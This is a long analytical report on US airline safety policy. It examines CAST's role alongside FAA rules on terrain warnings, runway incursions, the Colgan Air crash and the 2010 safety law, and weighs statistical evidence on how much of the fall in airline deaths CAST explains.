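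The association had also asked the FAA to delay the rule until a joint analysis team for private flying had reported, because the team might find a cheaper alternative. The manufacturers' association, whose representative was that team's industry co-chair, asked for the same delay. The FAA answered that the team had finished its report in April 1999 and was emphasising training, which would not be enough, because airline pilots had access to the best training in the world and still flew working aircraft into the ground. The FAA wrote that waiting for more research while people died would be "a dereliction of duty".

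A joint team can therefore help its members agree on a rule, but it can also give them a reason to postpone one. In this case the attempt to delay failed because the FAA didn't need the private flying team's consent and wrote the rule without it.

### What CAST added

CAST did not invent the device, make the case for it after the Cali crash or persuade the large airlines to start buying it. Its final report on terrain came after the rule, but the team did not wait for the report to send its most urgent measures forward for approval. The FAA also used CAST's position in the argument over the rule, telling the private flying groups that the airline analysis team had seen the limits of training and had made the new warning system its main measure. Because airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions were on that team, it was harder to present the device as a regulator's idea that the industry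 thought unnecessary.

CAST's more distinctive contribution was the work around the device. The rule did not create any new training requirement. The Independent Pilots Association, a pilots' union, criticised this, and the FAA replied that existing rules already obliged airlines to train crews on new equipment. CAST's plan was more specific. Duke (2003), in *Safer Skies Position Report*, an article for the airline pilots' union magazine, lists 23 measures that CAST had completed by April 2003. Besides the warning system, they include:

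- standard procedures for airlines to adopt against terrain accidents
- training in how to escape when the alarm sounds
- training for air traffic controllers in warning crews who are too low
- approaches in which the aircraft descends at a constant rate instead of in steps

Each of these makes a terrain accident less likely even if the device fails or a crew responds badly. They also required several organisations to act together. According to GAO, for the warning system alone, the FAA had to certify the equipment, manufacturers had to install it, airlines had to change their manuals and train their pilots, and FAA inspectors needed new guidance to check all of this.

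Most of these measures also came from earlier work by others. Without CAST, most large jets would very probably still have received the new system by 2005. Widespread use of the training and procedures would have been less certain, because no single rule required them and many airlines would have had to adopt them separately.

### Terrain accidents since 2000

Between 1988 and 1997, six fatal terrain accidents involving larger US commercial aircraft killed 339 people. At that rate, about three more would have happened in the following five years, but Duke reports none. If such accidents happen at random and the risk had not changed, the chance of five years without one would be about 5 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that the risk had fallen, but it doesn't show whether the cause was the device, training, or improvements already under way before 1998.

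Airlines kept installing the system, and three years into the ten-year plan Flight International reported that more than 6,000 US-registered aircraft had it. In May 2006, a year after the final deadline, Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, told CAST that no US-registered aeroplane fitted with the system had ever had such an accident. The FAA's accident investigators did not know of one anywhere in the world. Potter called the system "a stunning success", but worked for the FAA, which had written the rule. Still, the claim about accidents is easy to check, because a fatal crash of this kind is hard to miss.

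The perfect record ended in August 2013, when a UPS cargo aircraft with the system flew into the ground short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The NTSB found that the crew had continued an unstable approach in the dark and had not kept track of their altitude. It also found that a newer version of the warning software, which UPS had not installed, would have alerted them several seconds earlier. The FAA's rule required the device, but the protection still depended on the airline updating the software and the crew flying the approach properly.

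The system was also never meant to cover every aircraft. Small commuter aircraft with nine or fewer seats had 16 fatal terrain accidents between 1988 and 1997, far more than larger aircraft, although they killed only 38 people. Most accidents involving the small aircraft happened in Alaska, where pilots flew into mountains in worsening weather. CAST passed these accidents to the general aviation committee, and the rule did not apply to piston-engined aircraft outside the airlines.

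### Why runway incursions kept rising

A runway incursion can be as simple as a private pilot missing a turn in fog and taxiing in front of an airliner that is taking off. In the 1990s the FAA counted a runway incursion when an aircraft, vehicle, person or object on the ground created a collision hazard or came too close to an aircraft taking off or landing, but only at airports with a working control tower. Safer Skies' definition also included airports without one.

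Incursions rarely kill anyone, but a collision between two full airliners could kill hundreds. The Transportation Department's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, told a House subcommittee in March 1999 that 11 runway accidents since 1972 had killed 719 people. Incursions had risen from 186 in 1993 to 292 in 1997 and 325 in 1998. The rate had also risen, from 0.46 per 100,000 take-offs and landings in 1997 to 0.51 in 1998, so more traffic did not fully explain the increase.

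The FAA had set a goal of no more than 270 incursions by 2000, which it described as a 15 per cent cut from 1997. It calculated this from a 1997 figure of 318, but its own database showed 292. A 15 per cent cut from 292 would have meant 248, whereas 270 was a cut of less than 8 per cent. In fiscal 1999 there were 321 incursions, 19 per cent above the goal.

The airlines in CAST could help prevent only some runway incursions. Pilots caused 189 of the 325 incursions in 1998, and private pilots were responsible for 121 of those. Better training and procedures for airline and other professional pilots might have prevented the other 68, about a fifth of the total. The rest involved private pilots, whom airlines do not train, or controllers and vehicles on the ground. Controllers at the busiest airports work for the FAA, which also buys the radar they use and sets the standards for runway lights,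 signs and markings. The FAA therefore had to carry out much of the remedy itself, as well as regulate others.

The FAA was slow to act on runway incursions. The NTSB repeatedly put them on its list of most critical recommendations in the early 1990s, and the FAA agreed with the board's proposals. GAO found that several of the corrections were still not in place in 2000, including better visibility at airports, better lighting and markings, and radar equipment to warn controllers of an impending incursion. In October 1998 the FAA issued a new plan with 51 actions. Of the 23 it had intended to complete soon, 15 were late.

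The inspector general thought the plan was very sound, but the FAA had not set aside the money for it. The agency had also agreed to eight earlier recommendations from the same office and promised to carry out all of them by the end of 1998, but by March 1999 it had completed only two. It had fallen behind on its data as well. Forty reports of errors by pilots and controllers between 1995 and 1998 still lacked a final investigation, including one from Reno, Nevada, that was more than three years old.

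CAST's joint choice of safety measures did not cause these delays, because its runway team was still analysing the problem in April 2000. The delays show that agreement achieves little when nobody can make the responsible organisation act. Airlines had to pay for terrain warnings, but they could buy a finished product, and the FAA could force any airline that refused. The FAA had to pay for much of the runway work itself, and neither the NTSB nor the airlines and unions on CAST could order it to do so. Congress could, because it controlled the FAA's budget, and a congressional spending subcommittee heard the inspector general's complaint.

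CAST eventually added measures of its own. Its analysts studied near-misses as well as accidents because there were so few fatal runway collisions to learn from. By 2003 it had completed standard procedures for private pilots moving around airports and approved eight more runway measures, according to Duke.

Duke also reports that no US airline had a fatal runway incursion in the five years to early 2003. The record for terrain accidents was the same, although the remedy for those was spreading quickly and the one for runway incursions was badly behind. The runway record is much weaker evidence of improvement, because there had been only four fatal runway incursions in the previous ten years. At that rate, a five-year gap would happen by chance about one time in seven.

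### Runway safety after 2003

In July 2000 the NTSB pressed the FAA for systems that warn pilots directly. If a warning goes to a controller first, the controller has to understand it and then radio the crew, and that delay can turn a near-miss into a collision. The FAA later equipped 35 large airports with ground surveillance that alerts controllers. At some of them it also put red lights in the pavement that come on automatically when a runway is unsafe to enter or cross.

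In October 2007 the FAA adopted the international definition of an incursion, which counts any aircraft, vehicle or person wrongly on the protected area of a runway, even if no other aircraft is near. The annual total jumped from 370 to about 1,000, mostly because the FAA was now counting events it had previously recorded under another name, so totals from before and after the change are not comparable. The number of serious incursions, in which a collision was narrowly avoided or a significant possibility, is a better guide to the danger.

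Several runway incursions happened in early 2023. On 13 January an American Airlines jet crossed a runway at New York's Kennedy airport without permission while a Delta airliner was accelerating towards it, and a controller stopped the Delta take-off. On 4 February, in fog at Austin, Texas, a controller cleared a FedEx cargo aircraft to land on a runway from which a Southwest airliner was about to take off. The FedEx crew realised what was happening and climbed away, passing less than 200 feet from the other aircraft. Austin did not have the ground surveillance that the FAA had installed at larger airports, so the controller could not see where the Southwest aircraft was. The FAA gave the tower a simpler tracking display in 2024.

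## Loss of control and the law that followed the 2009 Colgan Air crash

In a loss-of-control accident, an aircraft stalls, rolls or dives in a way its crew did not intend, and they do not recover in time. GAO counted 26 such accidents among the 85 fatal US commercial accidents of 1988–97, more than for any other problem. They killed 567 people, about a third of the deaths in all 85 accidents. In April 2000, CAST had a team analyzing loss of control but no measures to address it, because it had started with better-studied problems.

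### What airlines were teaching by 2009

CAST later asked airlines to keep their standard procedures up to date, assess risks in their own operations and teach crews how cockpit automation behaves. Its training measures were all voluntary. The main one covered "advanced manoeuvres", including recovery from stalls and extreme attitudes.

This kind of training was still not the norm in 2009. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. According to slides the NTSB prepared on the Colgan crash, airlines trained pilots to respond to an approaching stall while losing as little height as possible. Pilots knew the exercise was coming, and it did not include recovery from a full stall. Colgan Air, a regional airline, followed this industry standard.

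Airlines had also been uneven in following other voluntary advice. In 2006 the FAA recommended extra training and supervision for pilots who repeatedly performed badly. When it checked in the summer of 2009, 76 of 99 airlines had a full system for this, 15 had part of one and eight had none, according to the FAA's *Answering the Call to Action on Airline Safety and Pilot Training* (2010). After three years, almost a quarter of airlines had not fully adopted a fairly modest recommendation. These figures combine large and regional airlines and do not directly measure how widely airlines adopted CAST's recommendations.

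### Flight 3407

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop flying for Continental Airlines crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground, according to Defense Daily's *Crew Errors Led to Fatal Colgan Air Crash*.

The aircraft had a switch that made the stall warning come on at a higher speed, as a precaution in icing conditions. The crew had the switch on but had chosen an approach speed for flying without ice, so the warning would come on 13 knots above the speed they were aiming for, according to the FAA's account of the accident, *Bombardier DHC-8-400*. They were also flying at 184 knots, about 50 knots too fast for that point in the approach. The captain reduced power and called for the landing gear and flaps, and the aircraft lost 50 knots in 21 seconds. Neither pilot reacted to the falling speed shown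 on their instruments.

The stick shaker then vibrated the control column to warn of a stall. The wing had not yet stalled, but the captain pulled back on the column, which stalled it. Another device, the stick pusher, then pushed the column forward to lower the nose, and he pulled against that too. The first officer retracted the flaps, contrary to the company's stall procedure.

In its accident report, *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the NTSB rejected ice as an explanation because the small amount on the aircraft had not affected the crew's ability to fly it. The board gave the captain's response to the stick shaker as the probable cause, and considered his actions consistent with startle and confusion rather than with his training. FlightGlobal reported that Colgan had made a similar case to the board, blaming the pilots for losing situational awareness and not following company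 procedures.

The board found that standard stall training had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall, and that pilots in other accidents had also responded wrongly to the stick pusher. The captain had long-standing weaknesses in basic aircraft control, but Colgan's training records were not detailed enough to show the pattern. The airline had also not used all the available information about the two pilots when judging their suitability.

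The board thought fatigue had probably impaired both pilots but could not tell by how much. Both had spent their last rest period somewhere unsuitable for rest, and Colgan had done little about the risks of so many of its pilots commuting long distances to their base. The board did not list fatigue among the four contributing factors, although its chairman, Deborah Hersman, wanted it included.

The board also called the FAA's system of safety alerts ineffective. Airlines were free to ignore the alerts, and nobody had to record or check how they responded. The same criticism applies to some of CAST's work, since several of its plans relied on FAA bulletins that recommended training without requiring it.

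### The families and the voluntary response

The victims' relatives organised as the Families of Continental Flight 3407. They travelled to Washington repeatedly, attended hearings and lobbied members of Congress for "one level of safety", meaning that passengers on regional airlines should be as well protected as those on major airlines. They could cite testimony from Scovel, the Transportation Department's inspector general, who told a House subcommittee that regional airlines had been involved in the last six fatal commercial accidents.

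The families also gained a place in the official process. The record of a U.S. Senate hearing in June 2009 includes written questions to the head of the FAA that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York submitted on the families' behalf. Their presence also changed the discussion inside the industry. That November, the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) admitted that many in the industry would have liked to trust commuting pilots to turn up rested. But this was hard to defend when a victim's parents, who "don't want to hear 'trust us,'" were sitting two rows behind.

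The government first tried a voluntary approach. On 15 June 2009 the Transportation Secretary and the head of the FAA called airlines and unions to a meeting and asked them for commitments. The FAA argued that safety improved far more quickly when everyone agreed on changes and made them voluntarily. Airlines operating 99 per cent of the aircraft in the US airline fleet replied to the FAA's request, and 94 per cent of the aircraft belonged to airlines that had, or intended to have, programmes for both flight data analysis and voluntary safety reporting. Wings' *Regional Airlines enhances safety programs* (2009) reported that the regional airlines' association gave a similar figure for its own members. The airlines responded quickly, but these figures include planned programmes as well as working ones.

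Limits on pilots' working hours were much harder to agree on. An FAA official told the Senate in December 2009 that the previous 15 years had shown how complex the issue was and how strongly the parties felt. More rest means an airline needs more pilots to fly the same schedule, so a change that unions welcomed could be expensive for their employers. In July 2009 the FAA gathered 18 representatives of airlines and unions, who met over six weeks and delivered recommendations on 10 September. A joint group could therefore do the technical work quickly once the FAA had publicly promised a rule. But the FAA had not published a proposal by the end of the year.

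Senator Byron Dorgan, who chaired the Senate's aviation subcommittee, said in early 2010 that the evidence suggested "one level of safety" was not the practice (*Senate Hearing 111-605*). The House had passed a bill in October 2009 by 409 votes to 11.

### What Congress required

The Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act became law on 1 August 2010. It required the FAA to regulate specific subjects by set deadlines, and the FAA then wrote the detailed rules.

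| Subject | What the FAA's rules require | In force for airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Every airline pilot needs an airline transport pilot certificate, normally with 1,500 flight hours | August 2013 |
| Rest | Limits on passenger airline pilots' duty that vary with the time of day, and at least 10 hours' rest before duty | January 2014 |
| Safety management | Each airline needs a formal system for finding and addressing hazards | March 2018 |
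| Training | Pilots practise recovering from full stalls and upsets in simulators, and airlines give extra training to pilots who perform badly | March 2019 |

The Act also required a database of pilots' records, so that an airline could see an applicant's failed tests before hiring. The database and the stall training closely match the board's findings on the crash. The families got several measures that airlines had been free to decline made into law, though the training requirement didn't take full effect until ten years after the crash.

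Industry still had influence after Congress acted. The FAA left cargo airlines out of the rest rule because it judged that the costs would outweigh the benefits, even though cargo pilots often fly at night.

### The 1,500-hour requirement

Before 2013, a first officer could join an airline with a commercial pilot certificate, which takes about 250 hours of flying. Captains already needed 1,500 hours. The new law applied the captain's standard to both pilots, but let the FAA give credit for academic training. The FAA now accepts 750 hours from military pilots, 1,000 from graduates with approved four-year aviation degrees and 1,250 from those with approved two-year degrees.

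Regional airlines objected most strongly, because they hire most of the new pilots. They argued that the requirement made training longer and more expensive, worsened a pilot shortage and threatened flights to small towns. They also argued that flight hours are a poor measure of skill. A pilot can build up hours by towing advertising banners in good weather and learn little about icing, automation or working with another pilot.

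The crash itself is weak support for the rule, because the captain had about 3,400 hours by then and the first officer about 2,200, both well above the new minimum. Supporters answer that Colgan had hired the captain with only about 600 hours, and that the rule would have made him gain more experience before he carried airline passengers. It might also have given other employers more time to notice his weaknesses. But the board's findings point more directly to what his training covered and what the airline knew about his record.

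Later evidence doesn't show a clear safety benefit from the 1,500-hour requirement. When the FAA adopted it in 2013, the agency's economic analysis found no measurable relationship between the 1,500 hours and accidents. The Pilot Source Study, a project by university aviation departments, examined the training records of more than 2,000 new regional airline pilots and found that those with more hours did not reliably perform better. Pilots who had studied aviation at university or worked as instructors tended to do well. The universities had an interest in that conclusion, and the study measured performance in training rather than accidents, but the result is evidence against treating hours as a substitute for good instruction.

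The accident record also can't settle whether the hours requirement improved safety. US passenger airlines had no fatal crash in the four and a half years between Flight 3407 and the start of the requirement, so their long safe period began without it. The rules on rest and training came within a few years of the requirement, which makes their effects hard to separate. The requirement may have helped somewhat, but the case for it is much weaker than the case for the stall training.

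### CAST's study of lost awareness

CAST returned to loss of control in 2010, this time concentrating on crews who had lost track of their aircraft's attitude (whether it is banked or pitched up or down) or its energy (broadly, its speed and height). The analysis team chose 18 events from 1998 to 2010, 13 accidents and five incidents, according to a talk by the study's co-chairs reported in *Airplane State Awareness* (Rosenkrans, 2015). Only two of the accidents were American, and one was Flight 3407.

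The crash of Kenya Airways Flight 507 in Cameroon in 2007 is typical of the attitude cases. *Loss of Control Due to Flight Crew Loss of Airplane State Awareness* (Andjorin, 2015) describes how the aircraft climbed into a dark, stormy night with the autopilot off, though the crew apparently thought it was on. Nobody touched the controls for 55 seconds while the aircraft rolled to the right too slowly for the pilots to feel. An alarm sounded when the bank reached about 35 degrees. The captain then turned the wheel both ways but mostly to the right, which made the bank worse, and all 114 people on board died.

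In the energy cases, the aircraft usually became too slow. In 2005, the captain of a West Caribbean Airways jet pulled back on the controls after a stall warning, as Colgan's captain did four years later. The West Caribbean first officer told his captain it was a stall, but the captain believed something was wrong with the engines.

The team identified 12 common factors. The table, adapted from Andjorin's slides, shows how many of the 18 events involved each factor, and in how many of those CAST's proposed measures would not address it.

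| Factor | Events | Left unaddressed |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | 18 | 10 |
| Ineffective alerts | 18 | 4 |
| No view of the horizon or ground | 17 | 0 |
| Poor teamwork between pilots | 16 | 0 |
| Confusion about automation | 14 | 9 |
| Wrong control movements | 12 | 2 |
| Weak safety culture | 12 | 3 |
| Gaps in training | 9 | 1 |
| Impaired crew, nearly always by fatigue | 7 | 1 |
| Poor knowledge of aircraft systems | 7 | 7 |
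| Maintenance problems | 6 | 0 |
| Faulty data from sensors | 5 | 1 |

Every event involved at least six factors, and Flight 3407 involved ten, which helps explain why CAST had no single main remedy like the terrain warning system. The counts do not measure how dangerous each factor is by itself. Pilots are often distracted without losing control, and Feary, Mumaw and Billman note in *A Summary of Results from Technologies for Aircraft State Awareness Safety Enhancement* that there are no public data on how often crews recover from these hazards.

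An implementation team then scored the proposals as earlier teams had. It set the cut-off at 4.7, which 81 interventions passed, and combined them into 11 measures. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014) gives eight of these to airlines:

- installing low-speed alerts where the manufacturer already offers them
- assessing the risks of test flights and other flights without passengers
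- finding out why crews depart from standard procedures
- checking the quality of training, especially when outside companies provide it
- practising stalls and upsets in realistic situations
- teaching crews to stabilise the aircraft before they deal with a fault
- practising abandoned landings in realistic situations
- training the pilot who is not flying to challenge errors and, if necessary, intervene

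The other three are features for manufacturers to put into new designs. One is a display that shows the horizon and terrain as they would look on a clear day. Another indicates which way to roll to recover from a steep bank, and the third is a control system that prevents excessive bank. CAST also asked manufacturers to study whether they could add such features to existing aircraft, and proposed research on distraction and automation, where the 11 measures left the largest gaps.

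The team predicted that the 11 measures would cut the risk of these accidents in the United States by about 70 per cent by 2018 and 80 per cent by 2025. It estimated that one fatal accident costs about $1 billion and that the benefits of the measures would be six to ten times their costs. Like CAST's earlier forecasts, the prediction depends on organisations carrying out voluntary measures as planned. According to Rosenkrans, some of the cockpit technology might not be widespread until 2035.

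The slow pace of design change matters because some newer aircraft also have poor alerts. Feary and colleagues studied 28 events and found that in 20 of them the sequence from warning to recovery failed at its first step, because either no alert sounded or the crew did not notice the one that did. Of 22 aircraft that gave no effective alert, eight had been built after 2000.

### Where compulsion was needed

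Pilot rest is the clearest case for a mandatory rule. Airlines and unions had opposing interests and could not reach an agreement. An airline that gave its crews more rest than its competitors would also have carried the extra cost alone, whereas a rule imposes that cost on all passenger airlines. The joint committee helped shape the rule, but someone outside the committee had to insist on having one.

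Improving stall training took both a law and technical cooperation. The board identified the gap in training, and Congress required every airline to fill it. But the simulators of the time did not reproduce a full stall realistically, so a pilot could learn the wrong response. Congress could not supply the aerodynamic data needed to fix this. Manufacturers, airlines and researchers had to work out how accurate a simulator should be, and CAST's plan included research on that question.

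The NTSB found that safety would improve if every airline had to run a programme to analyse data from its flights. But it also found that these programmes depend on confidentiality, which nobody could guarantee if airlines had to run them and share the results with the FAA. A mandate could therefore have done harm, because pilots who expect punishment have less reason to cooperate.

The hours requirement shows the danger of acting too soon, the opposite of the delay over rest. CAST would probably never have chosen it, since regional airlines could have withheld their consent and there was little evidence that it would work. Congress was able to overrule the companies that would bear the cost, but it also wrote a specific number of hours into law before anyone had shown that the number mattered.

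The safety management part of the 2010 law attracted much less public argument, but it may have done the most to strengthen CAST. It is the basis for the FAA's checks on how airlines handle the risks CAST has identified, whereas in 2009 an airline could ignore CAST's advice.

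## How much of the fall in airline deaths the team explains

On 28 May 2009, three and a half months after Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, CAST received the 2008 Collier Trophy. AviationPros' *NASA Shares Collier Trophy Award for Aviation Safety Technologies* (2009) ranks the trophy among the most prestigious awards in aviation. The citation, quoted by NATA (2017), a trade association for aviation businesses, credits CAST with "reducing risk of a fatal airline accident by 83 percent" and with two consecutive years without a death on scheduled airlines. NASA's *Aviation Safety Takes Center Stage* reports that the Air Transport Association nominated CAST. The association had helped to found CAST, so the award shows how highly the industry thought of the team but is not independent evidence of what caused the fall in deaths.

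The FAA has been inconsistent about what caused the 83 per cent fall, even within one document. One passage of its *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) credits CAST's cooperative approach, while another credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The second explanation is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much each factor contributed.

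### What the headline figures measure

Accounts of CAST give several similar percentages. Some describe the actual accident record, and others come from the measurement team's model of what CAST's measures should achieve.

| Figure | What it refers to | Period | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | Fatal accident rate | 1994–96 average to 2007 | Goal |
| 82 per cent | Fatal accident rate, five-year averages | 1996 to 2007 | Observed |
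| 83 per cent | Fatality risk | 1998 to 2008 | Observed |
| 73 per cent | Fatality risk removed by CAST's measures | By September 2007 | Model estimate |
| 74 per cent | Fatality risk removed by CAST's measures | By 2020 | Model forecast |

The estimates are easy to mistake for results. Matthews begins his article in AeroSafety World by reporting that the risk of fatal accidents had fallen 73 per cent, and explains only later that this was the measurement team's estimate.

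The 83 per cent figure must use an average over several years or an earlier baseline, because a comparison of 1998 with 2008 would start from almost no deaths. In 1998 one person died on the large airlines and nobody died on the commuter airlines, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. The 82 per cent in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team slides uses five-year averages, so its starting point includes the crashes of the mid-1990s.

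CAST also changed its measure. Its goal used the fatal accident rate, which counts an accident that kills one person the same as one that kills everybody on board. Duke lists ten fatal US airline accidents between October 1997 and January 2003. Five of them killed one person each, three in propeller strikes, one in turbulence and one in an evacuation. Another was the loss of a jet off California, which killed 88.

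Fatality risk avoids this problem by counting full-loss equivalents. Each accident counts as the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5. Adding up these shares and dividing by the number of flights gives a person's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*, a presentation on the website of the United Nations aviation body, lists 62 accidents with deaths on board in about 118 million US airline departures from 1987 to 2000. These accidents amounted to 43.9 full losses, or one for every 2.7 million flights.

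Aircraft size does not affect this measure. A 19-seat commuter aircraft and a jumbo jet each count as one full loss if everyone on board dies. That is right for a passenger who wants to know how safe the next flight is, but it means fatality risk can fall in a year when total deaths rise.

### Departures or flight hours

An accident rate also depends on what the accidents are divided by. When the FAA announced Safer Skies in 1998, it stated the goal in fatal accidents per million flight hours. By 2000 the FAA and the Safer Skies teams were using departures, while the Department of Transportation still used hours. GAO preferred departures because most airline accidents happen during take-off or landing, so a long flight is not much more dangerous than a short one.

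Suppose airlines make 10 million flights a year, averaging 1.5 hours, and have five fatal accidents. If the average flight lengthened to 1.8 hours and nothing else changed, an agency that measures fatal accidents per flight hour would report a 17 per cent improvement, even though the rate per flight had stayed the same.

### A large fall, mostly in the worst accidents

Comparing long periods shows the change better than comparing any two years. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, amounting to 13.9 full losses. The data for 1987–2000 include 77 such accidents, amounting to 43.9 full losses. The number of accidents per year fell by about half, from 5.5 to 2.8, while full losses per year fell by 81 per cent, from 3.1 to 0.6. These are yearly counts, not rates, and both periods include 2000,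 but neither fact could explain a difference this large.

The NTSB's figures, as reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, show a similar pattern. The rate of all US airline accidents, including minor ones, was only 28 per cent lower in 2001–2017 than in 1983–2000, while the number of fatal accidents fell from 71 to 23. One would expect this if CAST's decision to concentrate on the deadliest types of accident had worked, but better warning systems and aircraft would have produced the same pattern without CAST.

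### What rare accidents can reveal

If fatal accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of any number of them in a year. For an average of λ accidents a year, the chance of a year with none is:

**P(0) = e^(−λ)**

Fatal accidents averaged six a year in 1994–96. At that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−6), or about 0.25 per cent, which is about once in 400 years. If the average fell by 80 per cent to 1.2 a year, the chance would rise to about 30 per cent. The chance of two such years in a row would be about six in a million at the old average and 9 per cent at the new one. Chance alone therefore cannot plausibly explain the two years without a fatal accident in the Collier citation.

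The same calculation shows that fatal accidents are too rare to reveal the effect of a single measure. If a measure prevented a tenth of them, an excellent result for one measure, an average of six accidents a year would fall to 5.4. Yearly counts vary so much by chance that an analyst would need about 130 years of data before the change and another 130 after it for the difference to reach two standard deviations, a common test of whether a result is more than chance. At 1.2 accidents a year, the analyst would need more than 600 years of data before the change and as many after it.

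GAO wrote in 2000 that fatal accidents "occur too rarely" to measure how well specific interventions work. CAST cannot solve this problem by waiting, because each success makes fatal accidents rarer and the remaining ones less informative.

### The fall began before most of CAST's measures

The timing is evidence against the claim that CAST produced the whole improvement. Duke counts 16 fatal accidents in the three baseline years, or 5.3 a year. From October 1997 to March 2000 there were six, or 2.4 a year. If the true average had still been 5.3, the chance of six or fewer in that time would have been about 2 per cent, so the improvement was probably real. But in April 2000 CAST had measures under way on only two airline problems, engine failures and terrain accidents. Together these had caused less than one fatal accident a year on larger aircraft, so preventing all of them would still have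 left the average well above four.

In early 2003 Duke wrote that the industry had taken only five years to meet the ten-year goal, which he put at two fatal accidents a year. He also wrote that "precious few" of the 23 measures CAST had completed dealt with loss of control, the deadliest problem.

Part of the early improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad run. CAST was formed after what AeroSafety World called an unusual series of major accidents, and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one whatever anyone does. This matters more for deaths than for fatal accidents. The large airlines averaged 4.0 fatal accidents a year in 1994–96 and 3.75 in the four years before, so the baseline for the original goal was fairly typical. Deaths on those airlines averaged 262 a year in 1994–96 and 31 in the earlier period, so measuring CAST's success by the fall in deaths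 since the mid-1990s means starting from an exceptional peak.

CAST's claim fits the second half of the decade better. In February 2003 the head of the FAA said the accident rate had fallen by 49 per cent, and CAST's slides show a fall of 82 per cent by 2007. If the two figures are comparable, the rate then fell by almost two-thirds from its 2003 level in less than five years, while the number of measures CAST had completed rose from 23 to 47.

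### Other explanations

Regional flying was already becoming much safer. Commuter airlines had eight fatal accidents in 1991 and one in 1996, although they flew over a third more miles in 1996, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Commuter Air Carrier Safety Data*. GAO reported that their accident rate had fallen from about 2 per million departures in 1982 to 0.3 in 1996, as they replaced small aircraft with more sophisticated turboprops. New rules also required them to meet the same safety standards as jet airlines. Commuter airlines had six of the 18 fatal accidents in the baseline years, so eliminating those alone would have cut the total by a third. Safer regional flying can therefore explain a good part of the improvement, but not most of it.

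The accident rate for jets had long been flat, so there was no such trend to continue. Something must have changed around the time CAST was formed, even if CAST was only part of the change.

Newer aircraft probably account for some of the fall, but fleets change too slowly for them to explain an 80 per cent drop in a decade. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* divides airliners into four generations, the latest of which has computerised controls that help to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Worldwide, its fatal accident rate is about a third of the previous generation's. Airbus sells these aircraft, and the airlines that can afford them may also have better training and maintenance, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of the design. Even if the design accounted for the whole difference, moving half of all flights from the third generation to the fourth would cut the average rate by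 only a third. Airlines also retired still older aircraft, which would add to the effect.

The safety gains from new aircraft also overlap partly with CAST's work. Duke wrote that the measures that scored highest against loss of control included computer protection of this kind in new designs, but that CAST considered it too expensive to add to existing aircraft. The protection could therefore spread only as fast as airlines bought new aircraft.

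Some of the rules would have come without CAST. The FAA ordered the engine inspections and the terrain warning system, and the warning system very probably did not depend on the team. A former head of NASA's aviation safety programme praised CAST's members for volunteering to change instead of following a mandate, but these two measures, among the earliest and most concrete, were mandatory. *How the U.S. airline industry drastically improved air travel safety*, by the pilots' union ALPA, credits the 2010 law alongside CAST, but the law came too late to explain a fall that ended in 2008.

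Airlines were also changing how they found problems. AviationPros' *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%* (2006) lists computer analysis of flight data, anonymous reporting and extra pilot training alongside CAST. When United Airlines began studying its flight records, it found as many flights at the wrong altitude in a month as pilots had reported in a year. It dealt with the problem through training and new procedures. CAST's list of completed measures includes flight data analysis and voluntary reporting, but some airlines had such programmes before CAST adopted them. CAST's share of the credit therefore depends partly on whether these programmes are counted as its work.

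Flying has also become safer in the rest of the world. *Study* (Dizikes 2024), an MIT article about research by Arnold Barnett and colleagues, gives a worldwide risk of one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 and one per 7.9 million in 2008–17. In the version published by Energy Daily, Barnett puts the decline at about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, the risk would fall by 52 per cent over ten years without CAST.

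The American fall was larger, even though it started from one of the lowest accident rates in the world, where improvement should be harder. This is some evidence that something specific to the United States contributed. But the rest of the world is an imperfect comparison, because the global figures include American flights and other countries also used CAST's work. By 2007 China had committed to 27 of CAST's measures, and more than 12,000 pilots in the Americas had received training based on its work.

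### How far CAST's own estimate can be trusted

The measurement team's 73 per cent is the closest available estimate of CAST's own contribution. If it is right, CAST deserves most of the credit, because its measures cut the risk to 27 per cent of its original level and everything else combined cut it further, to about 17 per cent.

There are good reasons to doubt the estimate. Loss of control in flight made up 26.4 of the 43.9 full losses in 1987–2000, or 60 per cent of the risk. Even if CAST had eliminated every other type of accident, it would have had to remove more than half of the loss-of-control risk to reach 73 per cent. But its measures for loss of control came late and relied heavily on voluntary training that was still not the norm in 2009. The risk of these accidents did fall a great deal, but it is difficult to see how CAST's measures could have caused so much of that fall by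 2007.

The forecasts also changed little as the plan grew. In 2003 CAST expected 48 measures to remove 73 per cent of the risk. Five years later it expected 70 measures to remove 74 per cent by 2020. The team may have revised its assumptions in between, but the figures suggest that a small number of early measures provided most of the expected benefit. At the 2003 conference where the FAA reported a 49 per cent reduction, the airlines' trade body estimated that money already spent had reduced risk by 64 to 72 per cent. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the modelled reduction was already larger than the one in the accident record.

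None of these accounts isolates CAST's effect. The FAA and the Collier citation give the total fall, the measurement team estimates its own organisation's success, and GAO did its audit too early to judge results. Clinton Oster, Kurt Zorn and John Strong, three academics with no stake in the programme, argued in *Improving Air Safety* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2001) that Safer Skies would help but focused too much on past accidents and on pilots. They wrote before most of the measures were in place.

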